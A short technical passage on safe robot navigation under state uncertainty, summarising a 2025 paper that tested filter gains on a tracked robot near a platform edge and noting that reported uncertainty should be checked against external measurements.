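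The state estimator may also report its own uncertainty. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) used such an estimator on a tracked robot with a depth camera, which drove on a raised platform it could fall from. With a fixed-gain filter, the robot braked early and strayed further from its path. With a less conservative filter, whose gains did not respond to changes in the reported uncertainty, the real robot became unsafe. The paper's method adjusts the gains during the run. This can't protect against errors that the estimator fails to report, so an auditor should compare the reported uncertainty with errors measured by an external instrument.
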